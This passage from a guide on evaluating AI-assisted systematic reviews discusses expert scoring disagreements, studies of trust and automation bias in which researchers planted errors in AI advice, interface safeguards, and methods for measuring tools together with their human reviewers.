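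Suppose one expert gives five drafts 4, 3, 3, 2 and 1 points, and a stricter colleague gives them 3, 2, 2, 1 and 0. Their scores are perfectly correlated but never match. The mean squared difference between their scores (*D*ₒ) is 1, and the difference expected by chance (*D*ₑ) is 3.08, so the weighted kappa is 0.68. If both experts score every draft, the strictness doesn't affect how the drafts compare, because it lowers all the totals equally. But if the lenient expert scores only tool A's drafts and the strict one only tool B's, tool A will look better than it is.

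### When qualified experts disagree

An adjudicator should first find out why the experts differ. Suppose two experts disagree about whether "boosters probably reduce admissions" is too strong. If one overlooked a trial, the adjudicator can show her the paper and she can change her score.

Experts may also disagree because the scoring sheet defines a criterion unclearly. In *Core open science practices in major medical journals*, a test of automated data extraction, adjudicators corrected about a third of the "data sharing" labels they audited. They attributed this to disagreement over the definition, not to oversight. When a definition is unclear, the evaluators should clarify it and have everyone rescore that criterion on every draft, including those on which the experts happened to agree.

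Sometimes both experts know the facts but weigh them differently. One may think that most of a booster's apparent benefit arises because healthier people are more willing to get it, while the other thinks the studies adjusted for this well enough. The adjudicator should keep both scores and the reasons for them, because choosing one score or averaging them would hide information the committee needs. The adjudicator should also check whether the draft acknowledges the dispute. If the dispute could change the recommendation, it should go to the committee under the escalation rules.

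Averages can hide serious warnings. Four scores of 3 have the same mean as three scores of 4 and one of 0. If the 0 came from the only vaccine-safety doctor on the panel, the evaluators should investigate it before they report any average.

### The CoSLR study of trust in unchecked drafts

Experts have to examine a draft when they score it, but in everyday work they may accept it without examining it. In *Checkpoints Are Not Enough*, Islam, Sami and colleagues (2026) studied willingness to accept drafts this way using CoSLR, a system whose AI agents help plan a review, analyse papers and write the report. At mandatory checkpoints, a person approves the search strategy, selects the papers and validates the final report.

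The study had 63 participants, mostly students and researchers in software engineering. They watched a short tutorial, tried a simplified review for about 15 minutes, and filled in a questionnaire. In one item, they rated how far they trusted the generated summaries and reports without additional human checking, from 1 (very low) to 5 (very high).

| Trust without further checking | Participants |
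|---|---|
| Low (1 or 2) | 19 (30.2%) |
| Neutral (3) | 22 (34.9%) |
| High (4 or 5) | 22 (34.9%) |

Of the 63 participants, 27 also rated the system's usability highly. Islam and colleagues conclude that an interface can be pleasant to use without making people check its output. Meeting CESAR's usability threshold likewise doesn't show that people check the output, so it can't replace the thresholds for accuracy.

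Participants who trusted the output more also expected to save more time (a correlation of 0.30). However, nobody completed a full review, and the questionnaire had no option for "no time saved." High trust was less common among researchers (30.0 percent) than among other participants (43.5 percent), but the study was too small to establish that the difference was real.

The result is a reason to worry about careless checking, but it doesn't measure it. Participants reported an attitude after a trial run with nothing at stake, and someone who gives a 4 for trust might still check a report before publishing it. The study also didn't measure how accurate CoSLR's reports were, so it can't show whether participants trusted them too much. To find out, researchers have to give people output with known errors and watch what they do.

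### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without enough checking. The best experiments on it come from diagnosis.

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes a study in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings among inexperienced radiologists fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent. Very experienced radiologists did better, but their share still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

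Training doesn't remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, and those who received error-free advice scored 84.9 percent. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). About 70 percent of participants consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician.

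The average probably understates the effect of a wrong recommendation, because three of the six cases contained no error. But both groups had AI help, so part of the gap may reflect the benefit of good advice rather than the harm of bad advice. A third group working without AI would have separated the two effects.

Evidence reviewers might do better than these doctors because they can often look up the right answer. A reviewer who doubts a figure for hospital admissions can open the paper, while a radiologist has only the image and her own judgement. Human checking can work. *For the record*, a review of software that writes clinical notes, cites a finding that clinically significant errors fell from 63.6 to 7.8 percent after human review of speech-recognition notes. But it warns that omissions are hard to spot, because the reader has to notice something that isn't there.

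A tool can bias reviewers even when it doesn't recommend which studies to include. *A systematic literature review (SLR) on the adoption of artificial intelligence-assisted SLRS* raises the concern that a ranked list of abstracts may influence which ones reviewers include. A reviewer may dismiss a borderline study at position 4,000 because it is ranked so low.

### Changing the interface

A reviewer who answers before seeing the AI's answer should be less influenced by it. On EviStreams, the data-extraction platform, both reviewers see the AI's value first. Hiding that value would make their judgements independent of the tool, but would lose most of the time it saves. A compromise is to hide only the most important values, such as those that enter the meta-analysis. If eight studies each have ten such values, extracting all 80 by hand at two minutes each takes less than three hours.

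People may resist interfaces that make them think harder about AI suggestions. Islam and colleagues cite an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which such interfaces reduced over-reliance, but participants rated them as less useful. An evaluator who chose an interface by satisfaction scores might therefore choose the one whose users miss the most errors.

Warning signals have some experimental support. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes a trial in which 72 doctors with AI training assessed six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. The advice contained deliberate errors in three of the cases. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on benchmark tests, plus an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the other doctors (95% confidence interval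 1.4 to 13.9).

The trial can't show which part of the warning helped. Three models from different families supplied the case ratings, and they may find errors researchers planted more easily than errors that models tend to share. If all the models misread the same confusing table, the light would turn green and the reviewer might check less carefully than she would without it.

The tests of EviStreams didn't measure whether showing source passages helps reviewers catch errors, and even a genuine quotation can mislead. An interface could require reviewers to enter the group and time point from the original page before they can accept a value.

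EviStreams and ReviewPilot require a quotation or a reason only from reviewers who change the AI's answer. This protects correct answers, but it also makes accepting a wrong answer easier than correcting it. For the main results, reviewers should have to give a reason whether they accept the AI's value or change it.

Islam and colleagues suggest matching the effort to the risk, with demanding checks for inclusion decisions and the final synthesis and lighter ones elsewhere. They haven't tested this, but a review team could do so by randomly assigning papers to different interfaces and measuring how many errors reviewers catch, how many correct answers they change to wrong ones, and how long they take.

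### The planted-error test

Both trials of doctors inserted known errors into AI output. A review team can use the same method to find out how well its own experts check drafts:

1. Take a draft that two people have already corrected against the papers.
2. Insert errors like those the tool makes in practice, such as a three-month result in place of a six-month one, a missing harm, or "reduces" in place of "may reduce".
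3. Randomly give some reviewers this version and others the corrected one. Tell everyone that drafts may contain errors, but not how many or where.
4. Record which errors they catch, which correct statements they wrongly change, and how long they take.
5. Tell the reviewers about the errors afterwards, and make sure that nobody can mistake the test version for the real draft.

The planted errors have to be realistic. If the team plants a trial with more deaths than participants and most reviewers catch it, the team will learn little about how reviewers handle plausible mistakes. The best source is a list of errors the tool made in earlier reviews, including some that reviewers missed at the time.

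The error rate matters too. In the mammogram experiment, 30 percent of the later suggestions were wrong. Reviewers who find an error every few minutes will probably stay alert, but they may stop looking if only 2 percent of items are wrong. To include 40 errors at that rate, the team needs 2,000 items. If reviewers catch 28 of the 40, their catch rate is 70 percent, with a 95 percent confidence interval of about 55 to 82 percent. Their catch rate in everyday work may be lower, because people tend to check more carefully when they know they are being tested.

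### Measuring the tool and its reviewers together

A more accurate tool can lead to a less accurate review. Suppose a team tries two tools on the same task.

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the draft | 50 | 20 |
| Share that reviewers catch | 70% | 20% |
| Errors corrected | 35 | 4 |
| Errors left | 15 | 16 |

Tool B makes 60 percent fewer errors than the other tool, but its finished review contains one more because reviewers catch a smaller share of them. Testing the tools without reviewers couldn't show this. B's errors are more plausible, and reviewers who rarely find a mistake may also read less carefully. If they caught 25 percent of B's errors instead of 20, the two reviews would be equally accurate, and at 30 percent B's would be more accurate.

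Tool B may still be the better choice. At ten minutes per correction, reviewers would spend almost six hours correcting A's draft and 40 minutes correcting B's. One extra error might be acceptable if it concerns a study's publication year, but not if it reverses the main result. The team therefore has to compare major errors separately and count the time experts spend on corrections.

The committee also needs to know how well people would do without either tool. Suppose the whole job takes 45 expert hours with tool A and 35 with tool B. If people would take 60 hours without a tool and leave 18 errors, both tools save time and improve the review. If they would take 60 hours but leave only eight errors, both tools save time but make the review worse, and the committee has to decide whether the hours saved justify the extra errors.

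Researchers have begun to ask for this kind of comparison. *Writing literature reviews with AI* (2026) notes that questions about total time, including validation, and the effect on the quality of the final review remain largely unexplored. *Evaluating AI-based Scientific Knowledge Synthesis with Epidemiological Systematic Reviews* (2026) calls for measuring directly how much the tools help people. The test of Claude inside six reviews measured this for data extraction, including the time saved, but not for a whole review.

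A fair comparison would randomly assign similar review questions to teams working with and without the tool. It should count everyone's hours, including time spent choosing and setting up the tool, writing prompts, checking, correcting and settling disagreements. Experts who don't know which method produced each review should then score the finished reviews and look for remaining errors. If the tool's reviews contain more major errors, or take as many expert hours without being any better, the team should work without it, even if its experts liked the drafts.
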